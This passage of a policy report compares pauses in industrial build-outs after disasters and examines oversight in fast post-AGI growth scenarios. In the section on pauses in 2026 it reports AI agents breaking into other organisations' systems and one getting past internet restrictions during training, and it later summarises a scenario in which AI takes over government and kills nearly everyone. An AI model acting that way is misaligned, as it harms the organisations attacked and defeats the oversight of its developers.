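Japan replaced the lost power mostly with imported gas, oil and coal, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi examined whether the higher prices killed people by comparing regions, since prices rose more in those that had depended more on nuclear power. They found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

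The 2019 version of the study estimates that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities that have 28% of Japan's population. If prices had the same effect elsewhere in Japan, the national total would be about 4,600. By comparison, the study cites estimates of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 from radiation. It concludes that, nationally, higher electricity prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did.

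The national figure is uncertain because people in small towns may heat their homes differently from people in big cities. The comparison also leaves out the main purpose of the shutdown, preventing another accident. Still, most of the deaths it counts came from the response to the accident, and only a small share from radiation. A fleet-wide stop can therefore itself do serious harm, particularly if it halts facilities that people already rely on.

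#### China's freeze on new reactors

On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima tsunami, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. It lifted the freeze 19 months later, in October 2012. Operating reactors kept running throughout, and construction continued on more than 20 others.

The accident's consequences lasted longer than the freeze. The government required newer designs and approved plants only on the coast, although companies had already prepared inland sites. It set a target of 58 gigawatts for 2020, below the 70 or more that planners had discussed before the accident, and reached about 50. It approved few reactors until 2019. From 2022 to 2025 it approved at least ten a year, more than any other country, but still none inland.

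### The Wenzhou train collision

China stopped another build-out the same summer. On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another that had halted on a viaduct near Wenzhou after a lightning strike. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172.

Railways had been built extremely fast. Investment in 2006–10 was 6.3 times that of the previous five years, according to Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth*. China Brief (2011) reports that a railway official blamed the accident on a badly designed signalling system and undertrained staff. Government investigators later found that the railway ministry had put the signalling equipment into service without testing it properly, and the government admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly.

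On 10 August the State Council suspended approvals of new railway projects, according to Associated Press (2011) and The Independent, and some train manufacture also stopped. Shanghai Daily's *High-speed railways to slow down* reports that officials would check the safety of approved projects that had not yet begun. The ministry sent out 47 inspection teams, according to AsiaNews' *China now "admits" that high speed trains are not safe*. Ni's *After Wenzhou Train Wreck, China to Implement Universal Slowdown* and Shanghai Daily report that the ministry also cut top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour on the fastest lines and from 250 to 200 on slower ones. The Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains* gives 1 September as the starting date for the speed cuts.

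Construction had resumed by July 2012, but more slowly and cautiously, according to Mass Transit's *China's High-Speed Rail Cautiously Back on Track* (2012). The slowdown also had causes other than the crash. The government had dismissed the railway minister for corruption in February 2011, and his successor announced a first round of cuts to train speeds in April. The ministry was also deep in debt, and in autumn 2011 contractors stopped work on many lines because it had not paid them.

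Before the crash, China planned to have more than 13,000 kilometres of high-speed line by 2012 and 16,000 by 2020 (Beijing Review, 2011). By official figures, it passed both targets in 2014, about two years late for the first and six years early for the second. The delay is approximate because officials changed their definition of a high-speed line. *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank report by Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, puts construction at 25,000 kilometres in about a decade. The network passed 50,000 kilometres at the end of 2025. The lower speed limit lasted longest, and trains did not return to 350 kilometres an hour until September 2017.

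### Two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

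In September an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

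Anthropic, a rival whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, also stopped some work. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies paused work voluntarily, and neither pause applied to other developers.

A build-out can also pause without an accident. In August 2026, for example, Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its electricity grid.

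### How long the stops lasted

The table combines these cases with earlier ones from shipbuilding, gas, dams and home energy.

| Event | Type of stop | What halted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ship fractures, 1943 | None | Yards repaired ships between voyages | – |
| Cleveland gas explosion, 1944 | One site, then industry | Large-scale storage of liquefied gas in the US | About 20 years, only partly because of the accident |
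| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | None | Plutonium production continued | – |
| Banqiao dam failure, 1975 | None known | – | – |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | One site | Three undamaged reactors | 6 to 20 months |
| Australian insulation deaths, 2009–10 | Fleet-wide | The whole programme | Permanent |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Fleet-wide | Most deepwater drilling | 4.5 months by order, 9 months to the first permit |
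| Fukushima, 2011: Japan | Fleet-wide | All reactors | 23 months with none running, over 4 years for most reactors |
| Fukushima, 2011: China | Fleet-wide | Approvals of new reactors | 19 months |
| Wenzhou collision, 2011 | Fleet-wide | Approvals of new railways | About a year |
| Rover pipeline spill, 2017 | One site | New horizontal drilling | 6 to 7 months |
| South Korean battery fires, 2019 | Fleet-wide | Many existing batteries and most new projects | 5 months |
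| OpenAI break-in, 2026 | One company | Some training | 2 weeks, then an open-ended pause from September |
| Anthropic break-ins, 2026 | One company | Riskier training and outside tests | Several weeks |

Most of the fleet-wide stops lasted between four months and two years, but well-known accidents are a biased sample. The lengths also depend on when a stop is considered over. The American drilling stop would be half as long if counted only until the formal order ended, and the Chinese nuclear freeze would be several years long if the slow recovery were included.

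### Why some disasters have a larger effect

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change regulation and others do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called the influential ones "focusing events". He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

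Birkland argued that a disaster matters mainly because it helps groups who already want change. Congress had argued for years about liability for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. The accident at Three Mile Island affected legislation less decisively because nuclear power had organised supporters as well as opponents.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and others, compares how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from little change to a complete overhaul of regulation. The book also examines permanent investigation boards, like those for plane crashes, as a way to learn from accidents without setting up a new inquiry each time. Such a board might shorten a fleet-wide stop if it could quickly establish which other facilities had the same fault.

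#### Visibility

None of the hidden accidents in these cases stopped a build-out. The Kyshtym explosion and the Banqiao failure do not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the public did not learn of them when officials did. The slow deaths at Hawks Nest did not stop work on the tunnel either.

Public attention to a disaster does not always stop a build-out. Newspapers reported the break-up of the tanker *Schenectady* in 1943, but the shipyards kept building. Living near a disaster does not always make people more cautious, either. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than some farther away.

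#### Substitutes

Governments are more willing to stop something they can replace. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, huge crowds in Ukraine protested against nuclear power in 1989, but after independence the country badly needed the electricity from its reactors. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 and lifted the ban in 1993. Qian found that the slowdown after Chernobyl was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel, which fits the idea that substitutes matter but also the theory that fossil-fuel companies lobbied against reactors.

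Japan is the hardest case for this explanation. It has little fuel of its own, yet its reactors stayed shut longest. It could import gas, but at a high price, so having a substitute seems to matter more than what it costs, at least in a rich country.

#### Shared design

A stop after a disaster does not always cover the facilities that share the fault, and it sometimes covers others that don't. After Three Mile Island, American regulators temporarily shut the other reactors from the same manufacturer. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union kept running its other reactors of that design, and Russia still runs several. After Fukushima, Japanese reactors of quite different designs stayed shut.

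Doubt about the people who check the facilities fits these cases better. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* reports the national commission's conclusion that the companies' mistakes "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". In Japan the public had lost trust in the regulator, and in Australia the government had hardly checked installers. When nobody trusts the checks, officials can't easily show that the remaining facilities are safe, so they stop them all. If this is right, bypassing review makes a fleet-wide stop more likely after an accident, even when the missing review would not have prevented it. The idea comes from a handful of cases, though, and nobody seems to have tested it on a larger set.

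#### War and rivalry

Governments did not stop the build-outs after the wartime ship fractures or the accidents at Mayak. In both cases they feared a rival more than another accident. An energy crisis can also delay a shutdown. Germany postponed closing its last three reactors from December 2022 to April 2023 because it had lost its Russian gas.

Rivalry does not always prevent a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work during intense competition. However, OpenAI's first pause lasted only two weeks, which is easier for a company to accept than a halt as long as China's 19-month nuclear freeze.

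#### Political openness

In a democracy, voters, courts and local officials can demand a stop or prolong one. Japanese governors refused to let reactors restart, and in 2016 a court shut down two that had just been approved. Courts can also end a stop, as one did for the Gulf of Mexico in June 2010.

In the results of Makarin and colleagues, democracies seem to stop building reactors for longer, but in 1986 they were also mostly richer than the other countries, had more reactors, and faced slower growth in electricity demand. Any of these differences could have made them build less even if Chernobyl had never happened.

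### Do authoritarian states stop?

Authoritarian governments sometimes halt a build-out after a disaster, as China did twice in 2011. It froze nuclear approvals five days after the tsunami, although the accident was in Japan, and railway approvals 18 days after the Wenzhou train crash. The American government took 38 days to ban deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. China's nuclear freeze also lasted twice as long as the American wait for a drilling permit.

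A weaker version of the view still holds. In both cases China stopped approving new projects but mostly let builders finish those they had started, so its reactors and railways kept opening. Nuclear power supplied only about 2% of China's electricity in 2011, and the country had plenty of coal, so it could pause approvals with little immediate disruption, whereas Japan gave up a major source of power. China has not yet faced a disaster after which stopping would mean shutting down something that much of the country already depends on.

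Comparing Banqiao and Wenzhou suggests that information matters more than the type of government. The Communist Party ruled China during both disasters, but it could hide only Banqiao. China was also much richer by 2011 and could more easily bear the expense of a delay. Wenzhou fits Birkland's account too, because a new minister already wanted slower trains and the crash gave him public support.

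The Soviet Union hid the Kyshtym explosion for three decades and kept silent about Chernobyl for two days. Its nuclear expansion ended only in the late 1980s, when political reforms allowed people to protest. After Russia became more authoritarian again, its government strongly supported nuclear power, and the country became the leading exporter of reactors.

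## What do scenarios of very fast growth after AGI assume about oversight?

Even a build-out as fast as China's high-speed railways needed human builders. Some forecasters expect much faster build-outs after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. They have calculated in some detail how quickly factories could multiply, but have written much less about who would check that the factories were safe.

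### How robots could multiply

Factories can make the machines for more factories, but not the workers to run them. If AI could control robots well enough to do all physical work, factories could make the workers too. Those robots would build more factories, which would make more robots, and output would grow exponentially. Forecasters measure this growth by its doubling time, which is how long output or the number of robots takes to double.

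Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. This might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and start building more robots. In the third, microscopic machines do the building.

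Davidson and Hadshar estimated in two ways how fast robots would multiply once they could build each other. The first method starts from American manufacturers, which own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add each year. If they made only more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might at least halve that time. The second method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The robots would need new factories, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour shortens it to about a year.

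The note is rough by its own description. It projects that growth will accelerate as robots get cheaper, until the number of robots could double in days or weeks. That later doubling time is based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, so it is much more speculative than the initial one.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar initial figure from more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used records of each industry's equipment and the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that if robots did the work and owners reinvested everything, the output of the whole system could double about once a year at the fastest.

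Today's economy grows far more slowly because there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. According to Binder, an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. At today's costs, one that reinvested everything but burned no fossil fuels would have a doubling time closer to two years than one, which is the nearest he comes to estimating how much an environmental rule would slow growth.

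### The first doubling

Those doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The United States would first have to build many more of the plants that make machines and metals. Binder expects the country's electricity supply, which is slow and expensive to expand, to double in about four years and then again in another two.

That forecast depends heavily on construction lag, the time between committing resources to a facility and getting its first output. Steel and robots committed to a half-built power station cannot be used to build anything else. The table gives results from Binder's model for an economy that invests half its output and runs its factories around the clock.

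| Average construction lag | First doubling of electricity | Further time to the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

Between the last two rows, each extra month of lag adds about three months to the first doubling. The effect is large because builders use new plants to build more plants and must wait again each round. Binder thinks an average lag of about four to six months is realistic once robots build day and night.

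Running factories around the clock also shortens the first doubling, from 4.3 years to 2.4 in a version of the model with no lag and no growth in consumption. Factories could run overnight because robots do not need sleep, although machines would still need time for maintenance.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) also reports that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. Some of that gap is probably due to review and some to slower building. If builders spend evenly over the project, the average lag is half the construction time, so two-year projects correspond roughly to the last row of the table.

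Denain and Rivière, of the research organisation Epoch AI, also estimated how many robots people could build before robots take over the job. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They estimated that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 huge factories, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

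People would therefore do much of the dangerous work at first. Binder thinks the boom might draw more people into factories, and many of them would be new to the job, as many workers were in American plants in 1942. Once robots replaced these workers, most factory injuries would end, but explosions and pollution could still hurt people living nearby.

### What the estimates leave out

Binder's lags do not include review. He measures building times from groundbreaking, by which point a builder should already have its permits. A more detailed version of his model, with separate lags for each industry, sets regulatory time to zero and keeps only physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to harden. Neither version includes accidents, or a government shutting other plants after one. Forethought mentions regulation only in passing, as one of several human factors that could slow the use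 of AI to direct workers.

These omissions are reasonable because Binder presents his figure as a maximum rate of growth. The figure is not a forecast of what governments would allow.

Review might slow growth less than an equally long construction lag, because an environmental study ties up few materials and builders can apply early. But applying early gets harder as growth speeds up. If the number of projects started doubled every year and each needed a two-year study, builders would have to apply for four times as many projects each year as they started. The reviewing agency would also have to double its work every year, and if it fell behind, it would be under strong pressure to approve projects without careful review.

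### The case for regulatory havens

Fast growth would also make waiting much more expensive for owners. If an owner can double an investment in a year, a month's delay costs nearly 6% of the investment, compared with about 0.4% at an annual return of 5%. An owner who ignored harm to other people would accept a month-long check only if it cut the chance of losing the whole factory by nearly 6 percentage points, about 14 times the threshold at a 5% return.

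Some governments might become regulatory havens, which attract construction by requiring less review. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, notes that rich countries often restrict new homes and power plants, but Dubai and Chinese cities have grown extremely fast. He argues that the rewards for allowing construction would be far larger after AGI. If the United States refused the new factories, the United Arab Emirates could accept them and raise its income a hundredfold. In his view, other governments would see the results and relax their own rules, partly because they feared falling behind militarily.

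One objection is that regulation held back nuclear power in much of the world. Shulman replies that a country with looser rules on reactors had little to gain. Its electricity would not have been ten times cheaper than power from fossil fuels, it could not have supplied the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons did affect national survival, and the great powers either built them or relied on an ally that had them. He thinks an automated economy would have some of the military value of nuclear weapons and far more economic value than nuclear power.

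Binder agrees that "regulations will undoubtedly slow deployment" but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, builders would go to another. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian regimes may have a structural advantage and could win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI. But China's two freezes on approvals in 2011 suggest that such governments do sometimes pause.

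Projects sometimes move to places with looser rules. xAI expanded from Memphis into Mississippi, and the gas ship that Victoria turned away went to Germany, but both places had rules too.

Shulman and Binder mostly compare allowing the build-out with forbidding it. A country that allowed it but checked the work would fall behind much less than one that banned it. Suppose output doubles every 12 months in a permissive country and every 13 months in a cautious one. After six years, output would be 64 times its original level in the permissive country and about 46 times in the cautious one, while a country that banned the build-out might hardly have grown. If review stretched the doubling time to 18 months, the cautious country would reach only 16 times. The argument is therefore strong against bans and slow procedures, but fairly weak against short checks that find serious faults.

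### Would people demand more safety?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that people who suddenly became rich would have more to lose and want more safety. Better monitoring might also help countries agree to slow down. Shulman accepted much of this. He thought that even supporters of growth might prefer the economy to double every year instead of every month. He compared the fastest case to living through the whole Industrial Revolution between two elections.

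He thought the difficulty was coordination, because each government can argue that slowing down alone would be dangerous. If the great powers could agree on limits that eased their military fears, he expected that "you could see a significant slowdown". He gave no probability for such a deal. He also thought voters would want growth to continue if they believed it would soon cure diseases.

Shulman therefore does not assume that oversight will disappear. But the dangers he discusses in this part of the interview are AI takeover, new weapons and shifts in military power. A treaty on these dangers could slow growth considerably without requiring any country to inspect its factories.

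### Special economic zones

In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China each set up special economic zones in 2028 to speed up their military build-up. The government waives "red tape", and an AI system plans the zones' factories and instructs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Drug regulators still review new medicines, though faster than before, and no industrial accident interrupts production.

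In the scenario, the robots have filled the zones by 2030, and their economy is growing "too fast to avoid pollution". The public would once have resisted further expansion, but AI now controls the government and the media, so it easily gets permission, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone.

Oversight fails for two reasons in *AI 2027*. In 2028 governments choose to give it up because they fear a rival, as they did in the nuclear arms race. By 2030 they can no longer exercise it. Shulman hopes that cheap AI lawyers and officials will make regulation easier, but in *AI 2027* the AI that officials rely on for advice also has the goal of expanding. This is a more extreme form of the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

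*AI 2027* is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a good future that also includes zones. Most people live much as they do now, near zones full of robot factories that make everything they need. If things went badly, he said, the sky might be filled with pollution and the people might be dead.

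His team has since proposed using zones to increase oversight. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement in which the United States, China and other countries confine AI-assisted growth to zones that they all monitor heavily. The economy would still grow by double- or even triple-digit percentages each year. Monitors would look mainly for dangerous weapons and signs of a new arms race, so the zones would still need ordinary inspectors to check for weak storage tanks and toxic waste.

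### What could hold a haven back?

A new haven would depend heavily on foreign suppliers. The tightest limit on making humanoid robots is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought all of it. AI chips are another weak point, because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. According to Astral Codex Ten, all of these companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries closely tied to them.

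Suppliers could therefore demand safety rules as a condition of sale. The United Arab Emirates, Shulman's example of a haven, accepted a similar condition in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation. This pressure would work less well on China, where robot makers, their suppliers and their customers are often in the same industrial clusters.

Pressure from foreign suppliers would also weaken over time. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy at first depends on shipments from the human economy but later makes most of what it needs. Binder writes that an autonomous sector would need no inputs from the rest of the economy. He modelled the United States, which already has most of the necessary industries, so a small haven would probably depend on imports for longer. Still, on his timetable, foreign suppliers might have only a few years to insist on rules.

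Insurers would have less influence. They can now refuse to cover a plant that lacks proper checks, and lenders often require insurance. But a haven could cap owners' liability, as the United States did for reactors, or insure the plants itself. If a plant earned back its cost within a year, its owner might go without insurance.

Foreign buyers could refuse a haven's goods, which would harm it while it still needed export income to pay for imports. But the fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations mostly makes machinery, metals and energy for its own expansion. The more closely a haven resembled that economy, the less it would sell abroad and the less a boycott would affect it.

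Pollution, by contrast, would become a bigger problem as a haven grew, and it would cross borders, as it did from Southaven and Chernobyl. Eventually the factories' waste heat could warm the whole planet. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman puts current human energy use at around 10<sup>13</sup> watts, and his figures imply that the Earth could sustain roughly a thousand times as much. If industry doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about ten years (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). He suggests that countries might divide the limit through quotas. A self-sufficient haven could refuse to join, since its neighbours could no longer pressure it by threatening its trade, and by then it might also be too strong to coerce.

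A haven might also close after a disaster of its own. In its early years, investors and suppliers could leave. An accident in one haven could stop work in others that used the same robots or software, much as China froze its reactor approvals after the Fukushima accident in Japan. But a government that was relying on fast growth would be reluctant to stop, particularly if it feared a rival. A self-sufficient haven could ignore foreign investors and might hide the accident, as the Soviet Union did after the tank explosion at Mayak.

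Even a self-sufficient haven would have to deal with latent defects. If builders introduced a fault into every new plant and the fault took two years to show, three-quarters of the plants in an economy that doubled every year would have it by then.

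## How much time would accidents take back from a fast build-out?

A builder who skips review saves time on every plant but loses time whenever an accident halts work. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of which effect would be larger in an automated build-out. The model below is this report's own and uses round numbers, so it illustrates which quantities matter most and is not a forecast.

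### A simple model of delay

Suppose industrial capacity doubles in a fixed time T and every plant is equally useful for building more plants. Accidents can slow growth by destroying plants, halting work, or leading governments to adopt lasting rules.

If an accident destroys a share d of all plants, the remaining plants need a time of T × log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − d)) to grow back to the old level, where T is the doubling time. Losing half the plants delays growth by a full doubling time. Losing 1% delays it by only about 1.4% of a doubling time, or five days if capacity doubles every year. At the same pace, a loss on the scale of the wartime welded ships, eight out of 4,694, would delay growth by less than a day.

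The formula understates the damage if an accident destroys one of the few factories that make an essential part, such as the precision gears in humanoid robots. Everyone who needs the part then has to wait, so the loss is more like a halt in production than a slowdown.

A stop after an accident delays the build-out because halted plants add nothing to growth. If a share f of the build-out halts for a time S, the delay is roughly f × S, and n such stops in each doubling lengthen the doubling time by about n × f × S. This estimate is slightly too high when the other plants keep growing, and too low when they depend on the halted ones for supplies. Reviewed plants have accidents too, so n should count only the extra stops that happen because builders skipped review.

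A lasting rule adds time to every later doubling. A rule that adds one month per doubling causes less total delay than a single six-month fleet-wide stop through the first five doublings, and more from the seventh onwards. A rule that delays the opening of each plant could slow the build-out by more than the delay at each plant, since in Binder's model each extra month of construction lag adds about three months to the first doubling of electricity.

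### When skipping review saves time

Suppose capacity doubles every 2.0 years with review and every 1.5 years without it. Skipping review then saves half a year per doubling, and there is a net saving of time as long as n × f × S is less than half a year.

| Case | Delay per doubling | Doubling time | Capacity after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | – | 2.0 years | 32 |
| Unreviewed, no extra stops | – | 1.5 years | 102 |
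| Unreviewed, one six-month stop of 40% of capacity | 0.2 years | 1.7 years | 59 |
| Unreviewed, one six-month fleet-wide stop | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 32 |
| Unreviewed, one year-long fleet-wide stop | 1.0 year | 2.5 years | 16 |

The last case assumes frequent disasters, with a year-long stop in every doubling. If there were only one year-long stop, the builder would make up the lost time within two doublings. Most of the fleet-wide stops in the historical cases lasted between four months and two years. Skipping review would lose time overall if four-month stops happened more than three times in two doublings, or if two-year stops happened more than once in four doublings.

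The timing of the accident also matters. Suppose a year-long fleet-wide stop comes during the first doubling, and the government then makes review compulsory. After ten years, capacity is 27 times its original level, compared with 32 times if builders had accepted review from the start. If the stop and compulsory review come after five doublings instead, capacity still reaches 54 times its original level.

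Whether skipping review saves time overall depends on how much delay the review adds. The recent American reactor studies ran alongside a longer safety review. Skipping a study like that saves no time, so even one extra stop would make it a net loss. If a short check adds a week to each doubling, skipping it saves time only if the resulting year-long, fleet-wide stops are rarer than one in 52 doublings, which is more doublings than any economy could go through.

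The faster a build-out is growing, the more output it loses to a delay of a given length, whether the delay comes from an accident or a review. If output doubles every year, a six-month delay leaves it 29% lower at every later date than it would have been.

The model counts only time. By this measure the Banqiao disaster cost almost nothing, because no known stop followed it.

### More plants have more accidents

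The number of stops per doubling is unlikely to stay fixed. If each plant averages one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation, 500 plants will have one about every 20 years. After five doublings, 16,000 plants will have one about every seven and a half months, even though each plant is as safe as before.

If those five doublings take five years, the expected total is 2.2 accidents, more than half of them in the final year. There is a 60% chance that no accident will have happened by the time there are 4,000 plants. Officials could easily take an accident-free record as proof that the plants are safe, though the next two doublings would bring 1.7 accidents on average.

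This can change which approach is faster partway through a build-out. If the fleet doubles every 1.5 years without review, growing from about 4,600 plants to 9,200 involves 10,000 plant-years of operation, enough for one accident on average. If each accident stopped the whole fleet for six months and review would have prevented all of them, skipping review would save time before that doubling and lose time after it. If review would have prevented only half, skipping it would start to lose time one doubling later. At 16,000 plants, a six-month stop after each accident would keep the fleet shut nearly half the time. Governments would probably find a narrower response before then, or stop expanding the fleet.

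The assumed accident rate is close to the record of nuclear power, which has had three core accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment* (Deutch, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to a pledge by 33 countries to triple nuclear power by 2050. Deutch, an MIT chemist and former CIA director, starts from the NRC's estimate of one large release of radiation per 100,000 reactor-years. He calculates that 1,300 reactors running for 60 years each would have an 80% chance of a serious accident, but his inputs give 0.78 expected accidents, or about a 54% chance of at least one. At the historical rate, those reactors would have about 12 core accidents.

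There is some reason to prefer the historical rate. Safety analysts predict accidents by listing the ways equipment can fail and combining the probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares such predictions with experience. Even a cautious estimate implied about one core-damage event in the industry's history up to then, but there had been three to five, depending on how the three Fukushima reactors are counted. The prediction for large releases of radioactive material was 0.1, and there had been two to four. These numbers are very small, and several of the reactors were old designs, but both predictions were too low. Deutch also expects up to two-thirds of the new reactors to be in countries with no experience of running them.

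He adds that an accident anywhere would probably shut down reactors worldwide for some time. This overstates the evidence, since China kept its existing reactors running after Fukushima.

Accidents do not have to rise in proportion to the number of plants, because an industry can learn. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that accidents costing over $20 million had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. They expected the rate to level off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. To keep the total number of accidents per year constant, the rate per plant would have to halve each time the number of plants doubled, or fall by a factor of 32 over five doublings. The nuclear industry had decades to improve, and some of the improvement came after a disaster.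 Builders who double capacity every year would have much less time to find out what went wrong and change the plants.

Wheatley and colleagues also found that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage. When one accident can do more damage than all the others combined, a builder learns little from a run of small accidents about how much damage to expect.

### Identical plants that fail together

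In the model so far, accidents are independent. But automated factories would probably be copies of one another running the same software, so a fault in one would be in all of them.

Engineers often protect a plant by installing several pumps or computers that can do the same job. If each of three pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if 5% of the failures come from a fault that all three share, they fail together about once in 2,000 attempts. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), which simulates a nuclear plant's control system, notes that using different kinds of equipment reduces this problem but never removes it.

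#### Cracked pipes in French reactors

France built its reactors to a few standard designs. In late 2021 the operator, EDF, found cracks near welds in the pipes that supply emergency cooling water to its Civaux 1 reactor. It then found similar cracks in the three other reactors of that series and in one from another series. By the end of its investigation, EDF considered the 16 newest reactors the most vulnerable, according to its *Universal Registration Document 2022*.

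Nobody had expected this, because the pipes were stainless steel, which engineers considered resistant to that kind of corrosion. The cracks were also hard to detect, according to the French regulator, ASN. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors found them during compulsory ten-yearly tests designed to detect a different defect. EDF had to develop a new ultrasonic method to measure how deep the cracks went.

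The cracks caused no accident, but EDF shut all four reactors of the Civaux series and brought forward outages at others. Its nuclear output fell 23% from 2021 to 2022, and it had to buy replacement electricity at very high prices, which cost an estimated €29 billion. In the model, losing 23% of capacity for a year would delay a build-out by about 12 weeks. This is an upper estimate of the delay from the cracks, because ASN attributes part of the lost output to a planned overhaul and to maintenance postponed during the pandemic.

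Standard designs helped with the repairs. EDF decided to replace all the suspect pipes in the 12 reactors of the second series without waiting to find cracks in each, which let it organise the work as a production line. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking*, outages still ranged from five months to more than a year because supposedly identical reactors did not all have the same problem.

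The regulator had recommended since 2013 that France keep enough spare generating capacity to survive a fault of this kind, and its successor, ASNR, still does. ASNR points out that a uniform fleet gives inspectors a lot of experience with each design, but also means that one flaw can affect every reactor. Spare capacity is harder to keep in an economy that reinvests everything it can.

#### Robotaxis

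The clearest evidence about machines run by shared software comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waiting cars added to the traffic jams, and some blocked other robotaxis, as Stanford CIS noted.

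Waymo suspended service across the city until Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and was now adjusting them for its larger fleet. The check had worked in smaller power cuts, but it failed in this one because the cars made more requests, all at the same time.

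A more dangerous fault appeared on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety agency, lists 3,871 affected vehicles, all with the defect. Waymo began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June, 37 days after imposing the restriction, and had corrected the software in all of them by 29 June.

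A month earlier, an empty Waymo car had driven into floodwater on a fast road. That same day, Waymo changed where and when its 3,791 driverless cars could operate, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

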